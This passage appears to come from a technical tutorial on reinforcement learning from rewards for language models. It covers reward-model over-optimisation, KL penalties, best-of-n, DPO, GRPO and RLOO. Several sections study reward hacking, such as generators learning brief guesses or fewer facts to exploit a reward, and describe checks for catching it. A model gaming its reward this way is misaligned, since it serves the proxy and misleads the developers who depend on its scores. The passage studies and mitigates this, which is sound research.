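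AutoTraj withholds the trajectory score from wrong answers, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a brief response earns another. Careful reasoning is correct 60% of the time but never brief, while a bare guess is always brief but never correct. If the two rewards are added, reasoning averages 0.6 and guessing averages 1, so training favours guessing. If brevity counts only when the answer is correct, guessing earns nothing. With a 4-billion-parameter model, adding the rewards gave a pass@4 of 22.0%, and making brevity conditional on correctness gave 58.1%. Responses under the conditional reward were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

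### A critic trained with the generator

A fixed reward model stays the same after the generator finds a weakness in it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a critic alongside the generator. In the paper's main test, the generator writes a short biography, the critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong, and an external validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

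The method relies on a simple equivalence. A text meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one that it is most likely to fail. If R(x, y, c) is 1 when text y passes check c, the aim is

max over generators, min over critics: E[R(x, y, c)]

An ideal critic would need only one check per text, however many facts the text contained.

With an 8-billion-parameter generator, RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took about 439,000 checks, against 77,000 for RLAC. Training on ArmoRM, a fixed general-purpose reward model, gave 72.3%, though this lower result may be partly because ArmoRM does not specifically measure factual accuracy. On coding problems, training with a fixed reward model lowered one base model's average benchmark score from 50.8 to 49.1, while RLAC raised it to 53.2.

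Wu and colleagues tested whether the critic must keep learning by freezing it in one run with a 4-billion-parameter generator. With the frozen critic, 82.5% of the generator's facts were correct, against 81.7% with the learning critic. But the biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6, because the generator had learned to state less. In the coding task, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The validator also matters, since factual accuracy fell below that of the untrained model when the validator returned random verdicts.

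### Separating the generator's own samples

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks correctly. But reward training also depends on the size of the gap between two scores, which accuracy ignores. If a generator chooses between two answers with equal probability, the gradient that moves probability towards the better one is 0.25 times the gap in reward. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank the answers as well as scores of 0.2 and 0.8, but give a gradient one-sixtieth the size.

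Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the generator's own samples for a prompt:

Var[r] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²], with y and y′ drawn independently from π

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to Var[r]^(−1/3), where Var[r] is the variance of the reward model's scores over the generator's samples. Cutting this variance a thousandfold makes the lower bound ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Because the variance depends on the samples, a reward model can suit one generator and not another.

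The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter generator, using a strong reward model instead of human judgement as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of the generator's own outputs and other models' outputs. They also built a sixth that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

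| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on generator's own samples | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfect ranker raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. The gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to be extreme, so their order is more informative than their exact values.

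High variance cannot make up for poor accuracy. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward. Training on an imperfect reward model increased the true reward more in the first few passes than training on the true reward directly, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

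Before a run, a developer should sample several sequences per prompt from the generator to be fine-tuned, rank some of them using human judgements or a trusted test, and report the reward model's accuracy on those rankings and the spread of its scores within each prompt. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps between scores but also enlarges the noise in them by the same factor.

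### Over-optimisation

If training continues for long enough, the reward model's score can keep rising while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a method that most later studies copied. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of responses, optimised the generator against a proxy, and used the gold model's score as the measure of real quality.

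With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and another for reinforcement learning:

R_bon(d) = d (α − β d)

R_RL(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the RL curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the RL curve gives:

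| KL from start (nats) | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. More than half of the possible gain comes from the first nat. The gain peaks at about 20 nats, and by 150 the generator is slightly worse than when it started. The proxy score would rise throughout, so it would not reveal the peak.

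Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the generator drifted but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. RL also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL values are not comparable between methods.

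Overoptimisation can also occur in direct alignment methods, which train the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimisation in RL also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

### How preference data limits useful drift

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of N such draws lies about s√(2 log N) above the average. A KL budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as taking the best of exp(K) samples. M comparisons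 involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The expected gain can therefore be no larger than

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where K reaches the logarithm, extra drift cannot increase the gain. Data is a slow way to move that point: ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats to the useful budget. The formula levels off and does not turn down, so it gives a ceiling on the gain and does not explain why quality falls.

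To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Growth was clearly slow, but the first two fits were too close to tell which curve was right for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better. All these tests used samples selected or reweighted from a fixed generator, so the rule has not yet been tested with a generator that changes during training, or with human preferences.

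### When a KL penalty cannot help

Researchers use a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the reference model, hoping that this will prevent it from doing much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

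If a reference sample scores above t with probability 1/t², one sample in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and produces one of these samples the other 1% gains at least 10 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. Producing samples that score above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. If the high scores are errors, true quality has not improved. With a light tail, where the probability of scoring above t is exp(−t), producing scores above 1,000 1% of the time would give a divergence of about 9.9 nats.

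The problem also appears in the tilted distribution, whose normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. If the reward is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every β. A real generator has a finite number of possible sequences, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores could still dominate it.

Current reward models may not have this fault. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing that a policy could exploit without incurring a large penalty. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected true quality grow without bound. Independence is doubtful in practice, because a feature such as length can affect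 both quality and error. Capping the score is a simple precaution that rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but ordinary over-optimisation can still occur below the cap.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

Averaging several reward models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

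σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models whose errors are independent, each with variance σ², reduces the error variance to 0.2σ². If each pair of models has an error correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measured real judges and found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

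Disagreement between an ensemble's reward models cannot reveal an error that they all share. If every model overrates confident answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were better, and only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. This limits methods that use disagreement as a warning, such as taking the lowest score in the ensemble or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, two variants that *UMM-RM* (2025) lists.

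In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used up to five judges to pick the best of 32 answers. Compared with single judges, the five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overstated that answer's quality less. None of the more elaborate ways to combine their scores beat the plain average on correctness. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, which left little room for differences to appear.

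Retraining on fresh samples addresses a different cause, the generator's drift from the sequences on which the reward model trained. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and generator training, with a gold model as the labeller. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training each new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the generator from its original checkpoint each round was the most robust choice, because a generator that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. Their generator had only 410 million parameters, so the best number of rounds may differ for larger ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shortens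 the cycle by making small updates to the reward model while the generator trains.

### Checks during a run

The most important check is to score the generator's outputs with a judge it does not train against. The best judge is a program that tests the answer. If none exists, the judge should come from a different model family and be trained on different data, and people should label a sample of the cases it scores. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation between two held-out judges of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a single learned judge may be unreliable where no program can check the answer.

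The reward model's score and the judge's score should both be plotted against KL. In Wu and colleagues' biography task, the share of facts that were correct rose steadily with KL under RLAC. Under the fixed reward model, KL rose without a matching gain in accuracy, which is the typical sign of over-optimisation. Gains follow √KL more closely than KL, so measuring at even steps of √KL shows the peak better than measuring at even steps of training time.

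Length needs its own check because reward models often learn people's preference for long answers. According to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), evaluators now widely correct for length when they compare models. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, however, correcting for length inside the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A developer can compute the correlation between score and length among samples for the same prompt, then do the same for lists, headings and hedging words. Rewriting some outputs in a different style with the same content shows whether style alone changes the score. The raw number of facts matters too, since the frozen critic's advantage in factual accuracy came from biographies with fewer facts.

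The stopping rule should be set before the run starts. One workable rule is to stop after three checks in a row in which the independent score has not beaten its previous best by more than the measurement error, even if the reward model's score is still rising. The checkpoint to keep is the one with the lowest KL among those whose independent score is within one standard error of the best. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so smaller changes are weak evidence of a real difference. Choosing among checkpoints is itself mild optimisation against the judge. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about four points better than it was, so the final score should be measured on new prompts.

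## Updating the generator from one score per sequence

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a sequence's score. It draws n sequences for a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing any weights. Training has to beat this baseline to justify the compute it takes.

### Best-of-n selection

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability that best-of-n returns a sequence y when the samples come from the reference model:

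π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that one reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula holds because the best of n samples scores below a given level only if all n do. When each sequence is rare, π_n(y) is close to n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π₀(y). With n = 16, the highest-scoring sequences become about 16 times as likely, and a sequence with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

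The same factor gives the KL divergence from the reference model. The average of its logarithm over the selected samples is log n + (n − 1) E[log F]. For the selected sample, F behaves like the largest of n uniform random numbers, so E[log F] = −1/n. This gives

KL(π_n ‖ π₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64, so even a large n keeps the output close to the reference. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely sequence is far below 1. Prompts with short answers violate this condition. If a prompt has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

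Pass/fail rewards also leave the divergence below the bound. If 10% of samples succeed, best-of-16 succeeds 81% of the time, with a divergence of 1.42 nats. On a single prompt, selection multiplies the probability of every success by one factor and of every failure by another, so it produces exactly a tilted distribution, here with a β of about 0.27. On a prompt where half the samples succeed, the same n gives a β of about 0.09. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites a more general result that, under some assumptions, best-of-n approaches the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning as n grows.

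How many samples it takes to match a trained generator depends heavily on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write programs that draw pictures, and compared later checkpoints with an early one that was allowed more samples. The early checkpoint would need an estimated 1 million to 100 million samples to catch up. For mathematics, the paper cites an earlier estimate of 100 to 1,000. The larger figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, far beyond the sample sizes tested, so they show a large difference between the two domains but not its exact size.

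Selecting among samples can over-optimise a flawed reward model, just as training can, and it may help very little if the judge is weak. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites work on image generators in which a weak judge's picks were barely better than random ones.

Best-of-n generates extra samples for every request, whereas fine-tuning needs them only during training. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues used to test the token-level approximation, each update took 1,024 responses, so 1,000 updates would take about a million. Best-of-16 draws 15 extra sequences per request and reaches the same total after about 68,000 requests. Including the computation for the updates raises the number of requests needed to break even, and the comparison assumes that one sample from the trained generator is as good as the best of 16 from the original.

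### Imitating the best samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the generator to produce the samples that selection would keep. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a recipe in which developers sample 4 to 64 responses per prompt, score them, fine-tune the generator on the best ones, and repeat with the new generator. With a pass/fail reward, one round trains the generator toward the reference distribution restricted to successes, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β falls to zero. If 10% of samples succeed, the KL divergence of this target from the reference is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

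Capping the number of successful samples kept per prompt prevents most of the training from going to prompts that the generator can already solve. Without a cap, and with 16 samples per prompt, a prompt that succeeds 90% of the time contributes about 14 examples, while one that succeeds 10% of the time contributes one or two.

The successes can also come from a stronger model. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for software tasks that take hours. They first trained it to imitate 40,820 successful trajectories from the much stronger Kimi K3, then ran GRPO with eight attempts per task. On FrontierSWE, a set of 17 hard engineering problems, the score rose from 10.2 to 22.7 with plain imitation and GRPO, and to 26.4 with three additions to the tasks, data and reward. They did not report a score for imitation alone, so GRPO's contribution is unknown.

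If the samples come from the current generator and the reward is 0 or 1, the first step of imitating the successes matches a basic policy-gradient step without a baseline, up to a scale factor. Imitation raises the probability of successes but does not use the content of failures. It also usually makes several passes over the same examples, so later steps fit samples that the generator may no longer produce.

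### Weighting the samples instead of selecting them

A graded reward contains more information than a choice of winners. The tilted distribution π\* suggests how to use it: imitate every sample, but weight each one by exp(r/β). Minimising KL(π\* ‖ π) is the same as minimising

−E_π₀[ exp(r(y)/β) log π(y) ] / Z

In practice, developers can estimate Z from the samples by making the weights for a prompt add up to one. If two of eight samples have a reward of 1 and the other six have a reward of 0, then with β = 1 each success gets a weight of 0.238 and each failure 0.087. With β = 0.25, the weights are 0.474 and 0.009, so the generator is trained almost entirely to imitate the two successes.

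This method has the same target distribution as KL-penalised reinforcement learning but, like SFT, minimises the forward KL divergence. It can therefore reuse stored sequences if they came from the reference model or if the weights correct for their source. When β is small, a few samples get nearly all the weight, which reduces the effective sample size. If every sample for a prompt fails, all the weights are equal and the generator is trained to reproduce its own failures.

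### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown Z cancels. DPO puts the generator π in place of π\* and fits it directly to preference pairs:

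L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) )

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred sequence y⁺ and lowers that of the rejected sequence y⁻. The update is largest for pairs that the generator currently ranks wrongly. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover all possible sequences, the optimal solution is the tilted distribution. Beirami and colleagues accordingly list DPO and best-of-n fine-tuning among the methods that try to solve the same penalised objective.

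The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected sequences, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Because real data cover few sequences, the lost probability may go to sequences that nobody has judged. If a correct answer always beats a wrong one, the loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, and β no longer limits drift from the reference model. With β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 88% already requires the gap to widen by 20 nats. DPO therefore suits noisy human preferences better than repeated training on pass/fail results, where a developer can score new samples instead.

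### The policy gradient

Scoring new samples at every step leads to reinforcement learning proper. The aim is to raise the expected reward J = Σ π(y) R(y), where the sum runs over all sequences. A program that tests an answer has no gradient, but R(y) does not depend on the generator's weights, so only π(y) needs differentiating. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and log π(y) is a sum over tokens,

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ] = E[ R(y) (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) ]

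where sₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of token t given everything before it, and T is the number of tokens. REINFORCE estimates this average from samples. The reward stands outside the sum, so one number multiplies the gradient of every token in the sequence.

Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. Probabilities add up to one, so the mean of ∇log π(y) is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. A good choice for b(x) is V(x), the expected reward for the prompt. The multiplier then becomes R(y) − V(x), which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as the advantage at every position. With a pass/fail reward, this baseline gives success on a hard prompt more weight than success on an easy one, whereas both would count equally without it. It also makes the update lower the probability of tokens in failed sequences.

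### A group of eight samples

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO both sample several responses to each prompt and estimate the baseline from their rewards, which avoids training a value function. RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other samples. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight responses succeed. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. In GRPO, a success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. RLOO instead subtracts the mean reward of the other seven responses. For a success, one of those seven succeeded, so the advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a failure, two did, so the advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

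| Successes out of 8 | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure | RLOO, success | RLOO, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |

Within a group, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by a scale factor. This factor changes from prompt to prompt, so the two methods weight prompts differently. It is 1.75 when half the samples succeed and 2.65 when only one does.

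*BNPO* (2025) presents dividing by the standard deviation as a way to reduce variance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also changes the objective. With pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, rather than the success rate p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 1%, so an extra percentage point counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. An extra point at 99% counts as much as one at 1%, even though there may be little left to learn.

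Including a response in its own baseline matters less. With eight samples, it only multiplies the average gradient by 7/8 if no division follows.

### Why uniform credit is noisy

Giving every token the same advantage does not bias the gradient. Successful samples push up the probability of a filler word that has no effect on the outcome, and failed samples push it down. These pushes cancel over many samples but not fully within a single batch, so they add noise to each update.

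A small example shows how much noise a single score per sequence can add to an update. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 independent coin-flip tokens, with one adjustable parameter for each, and only the first token determines the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, every sample gives the first parameter an update of 0.25 in the correct direction and each of the other 999 parameters an update of 0.25 in a random direction. In a single sample, the combined size of the random updates is about 32 times that of the useful one, and the updates must be averaged over 999 samples to make the two equal.

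Real generators share parameters between tokens, but the noise grows in a similar way. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum of the token gradients to a random walk, whose variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The final reward multiplies the whole sum. At that rate, responses 20 times as long need about 20 times as many samples for the same absolute precision. *COPC* (2026) gives the exact variance for a response as the sum of the variances of the individual tokens' contributions plus twice the covariances between them. The covariances need not be zero, because the same reward multiplies every contribution. *VL Norm* (2025) measured the gradients of 128 responses and found that the variance grew roughly in proportion to length.

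GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its length, which limits this growth. It also penalizes each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer one-tenth as much as each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on the token-level objective, training with this division was stable but reached lower scores than training without it.

Li and colleagues reduce the noise by changing the baseline at each position. Their method averages the rewards in a group, with more weight on responses whose token gradients have been large so far. Computing those gradients exactly would be expensive, so it estimates the squared size of each one from the token probabilities:

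1 − 2π(yₜ) + Σ π(v)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With four samples per prompt, the method matched the results of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. It also avoided the sudden surge in gradient size that ruined runs with ordinary group baselines after hundreds of steps. The new baseline gives different tokens different advantages, but it does not identify which tokens earned the reward.

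The estimate also helps explain why uniform credit works as well as it does. Its average over the possible next tokens is 1 − Σ π(v)², which is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 99%. At most positions, a pretrained generator gives one token a high probability, such as when it finishes a word or writes the next symbol in a routine calculation, and these positions add little noise. The noise therefore depends more on the number of uncertain choices than on the length of the response. Many of those choices, such as which method to try, also affect the result, so applying the same score to every token often changes the generator in roughly the right direction.

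According to Zhang, uniform credit is a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. Large batches can make it work for longer ones. Zheng and colleagues gave every token in a response the same advantage and trained a 30-billion-parameter model stably on mathematics, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Each update used 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and took five to six GPU-hours.

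### When the samples come from an older policy

Generating responses is slow, so developers often split one large batch into several updates, and the later ones use slightly outdated samples. PPO and GRPO weight each token by w, the ratio of its current probability to its older one, and clip that ratio. They maximise

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and clip limits w to the stated range. If A is positive and w has already risen above 1 + ε, the token contributes no further gradient. The same happens if A is negative and w has fallen below 1 − ε.

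Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the token ratios are unsound. Reweighting samples from one distribution to represent another works on average over many samples, but each next-token distribution supplies just one. The ratios then add noise, which builds up over long responses. Their method, GSPO, gives the whole response a single ratio:

s = ( π(y)/π_old(y) )^(1/T)

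GSPO clips or keeps each response whole and weights its tokens equally. In a test, GSPO learned faster than GRPO when both started from the same 30-billion-parameter base model and made four updates per batch, even though GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of the tokens.

GSPO also removed a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. After each update, about 10% of the experts that the model chose for a given response changed, and the token ratios fluctuated wildly. To train properly, GRPO needed routing replay, which records the earlier choice of experts and reuses it, but GSPO did not.

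The sequence ratio may matter less than the clipping. GSPO's clipping range ran from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. Within GSPO's range, multiplying by s changes almost nothing. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the ratio as a weight and keeping only the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Also, s is a root of the sequence's probability ratio, so it is not the true correction for the sequence. When s is at the upper limit of 1.0004, a 1,000-token response has become 1.5 times as probable, and a 10,000-token response 55 times as probable.

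Five months after the GSPO paper, the same team at Alibaba published its first-order argument for the token-level objective, and its experiments were consistent with the argument. With one update per batch, the simple policy gradient was the most stable method, as long as it corrected for the numerical mismatch between the generating and training software. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. With two or more updates per batch, the team's mixture-of-experts model needed both clipping and routing replay.

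The later paper did not compare its token-level method with GSPO, so it does not show which is better. Both papers support keeping the samples fresh, which matters more than the choice of ratio. GSPO is a reasonable option for mixture-of-experts models and for batches reused for several updates, and *Glasseek* (2026) uses it to train search agents. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio obscures token-level credit and that tight clipping can slow learning. The first objection matters little when all tokens share one advantage. When they do not, the GSPO paper includes a variant that accepts a separate advantage for each token.

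### Where the KL penalty enters

Clipping limits the distance from the generator that produced the latest samples. The KL penalty limits the distance from the frozen reference model, which can be thousands of updates old. Training code usually estimates this divergence from the sampled tokens in one of two ways. With q = π₀(yₜ)/π(yₜ),

K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

K1 and K3 both have the right average, because q averages 1 over samples from π. Suppose the generator gives two tokens 50% each and the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.095. Both average 0.144, but K3 varies less and is never negative, so many developers prefer it.

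An estimator of the KL divergence can have the right average but the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting the estimate from the reward, where it is treated as a constant, with adding it to the loss and differentiating it. The true gradient of the divergence is E[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ∇log π(y)], where π is the generator, π₀ is the pretrained model and y is sampled from π. Subtracting the K1 estimate, log(π(y)/π₀(y)), from the reward gives this gradient on average. Differentiating K1 in the loss gives ∇log π(y), which averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the generator close to the pretrained model.

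| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | correct gradient, stable training | no penalty on average, often unstable |
| K3 | biased gradient, training collapsed | biased gradient, stable training |

K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, is stable because it amounts to a different penalty, the forward KL divergence at each token. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics using RLOO with five samples per prompt. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on all tasks. At β = 0.05, the smaller model's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, while the larger model gained more on mathematics. Scores fell as β rose. However, when the samples were many updates old, training without a penalty was unstable, and either of the two stable versions prevented this.

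That advice does not apply directly to GRPO. Yao and colleagues point out that subtracting the penalty before normalisation distorts the rewards. Suppose all eight responses are correct, and the penalty lowers four rewards to 0.999 and the other four to 0.998. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.0005, so the advantages become +1 and −1, as large as if half the responses had been wrong. RLOO avoids this problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

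For GRPO, Yao and colleagues compute the advantage from the original rewards, then subtract the penalty token by token. The penalty for token t is β times the sum of K1 over that token and all later ones, because an early choice also affects how far the rest of the response drifts. A penalty in the loss leaves out this effect. In their main test with a large model, the change improved pass@16 and kept the generator closer to the reference than penalties in the loss did.

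### Choosing a method

| Method | What training needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | nothing | few requests, or a reward model that still changes often |
| Imitation of the best samples | scored samples, in rounds | a first stage, especially with a stronger model to learn from |
| Reward-weighted imitation | stored sequences with graded scores | sequences that are expensive to regenerate |
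| DPO | preference pairs and a reference model | human preferences and a small computing budget |
| RLOO or GRPO | new samples and scores at every update | a reward that withstands optimisation, and a large budget |

A developer can try best-of-n first on any project, since it takes an afternoon and checks both the reward model and the generator. If the sample that the reward model scores highest out of 16 is no better than a random one, according to people or a trusted test, the reward model is at fault, and training against it would probably make the generator worse. If selection helps a great deal, the generator already produces good sequences, and one round of training it to imitate the selected samples may capture much of the gain.

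Reinforcement learning is most worthwhile when a program can check the answer, the generator succeeds on some samples but not all, and there will be enough requests to justify the training. RLOO is the simpler default because its objective is the plain success rate and a KL penalty can go straight into the reward. GRPO gives hard prompts extra weight, which helps if those prompts matter most and their labels are reliable, but amplifies the error if a hard prompt's reference answer is wrong. For either method, one update per batch is the safest setting, and more are worth trying only if generating samples takes most of the running time.

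Output length limits all of these methods. For a single answer of a few thousand tokens, drawing more samples per prompt usually reduces noise with less computation than a more complex algorithm would need. Extra samples take much more computation for agents that need dozens of turns per attempt, so it becomes worth using some of that computation to find out which turns mattered.

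## Estimating each step's credit from expected outcomes

One way to find out which steps mattered is to estimate how much each one changed the expected final score. Let sₜ be the prefix before step t, meaning the prompt and everything generated so far. Its value, V(sₜ), is the average final score that the current generator would get by continuing from that prefix. With a pass/fail reward, this is the probability of success. The credit for step t is

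Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At the last step, the actual score replaces V(sₜ₊₁). A step can be a token, a line of working or an agent's turn.

Suppose a generator solves a problem 40% of the time. In one response it makes an algebra mistake, and only 10% of continuations from there would succeed. It then corrects the mistake, which raises the success rate to 70%, and eventually gives the right answer.

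| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Correction | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Finish | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |

The credits add up to the final score minus the starting value, here 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. This holds for every response because the intermediate values cancel. Uniform credit with the same baseline would give +0.6 to each of the three steps, including the mistake.

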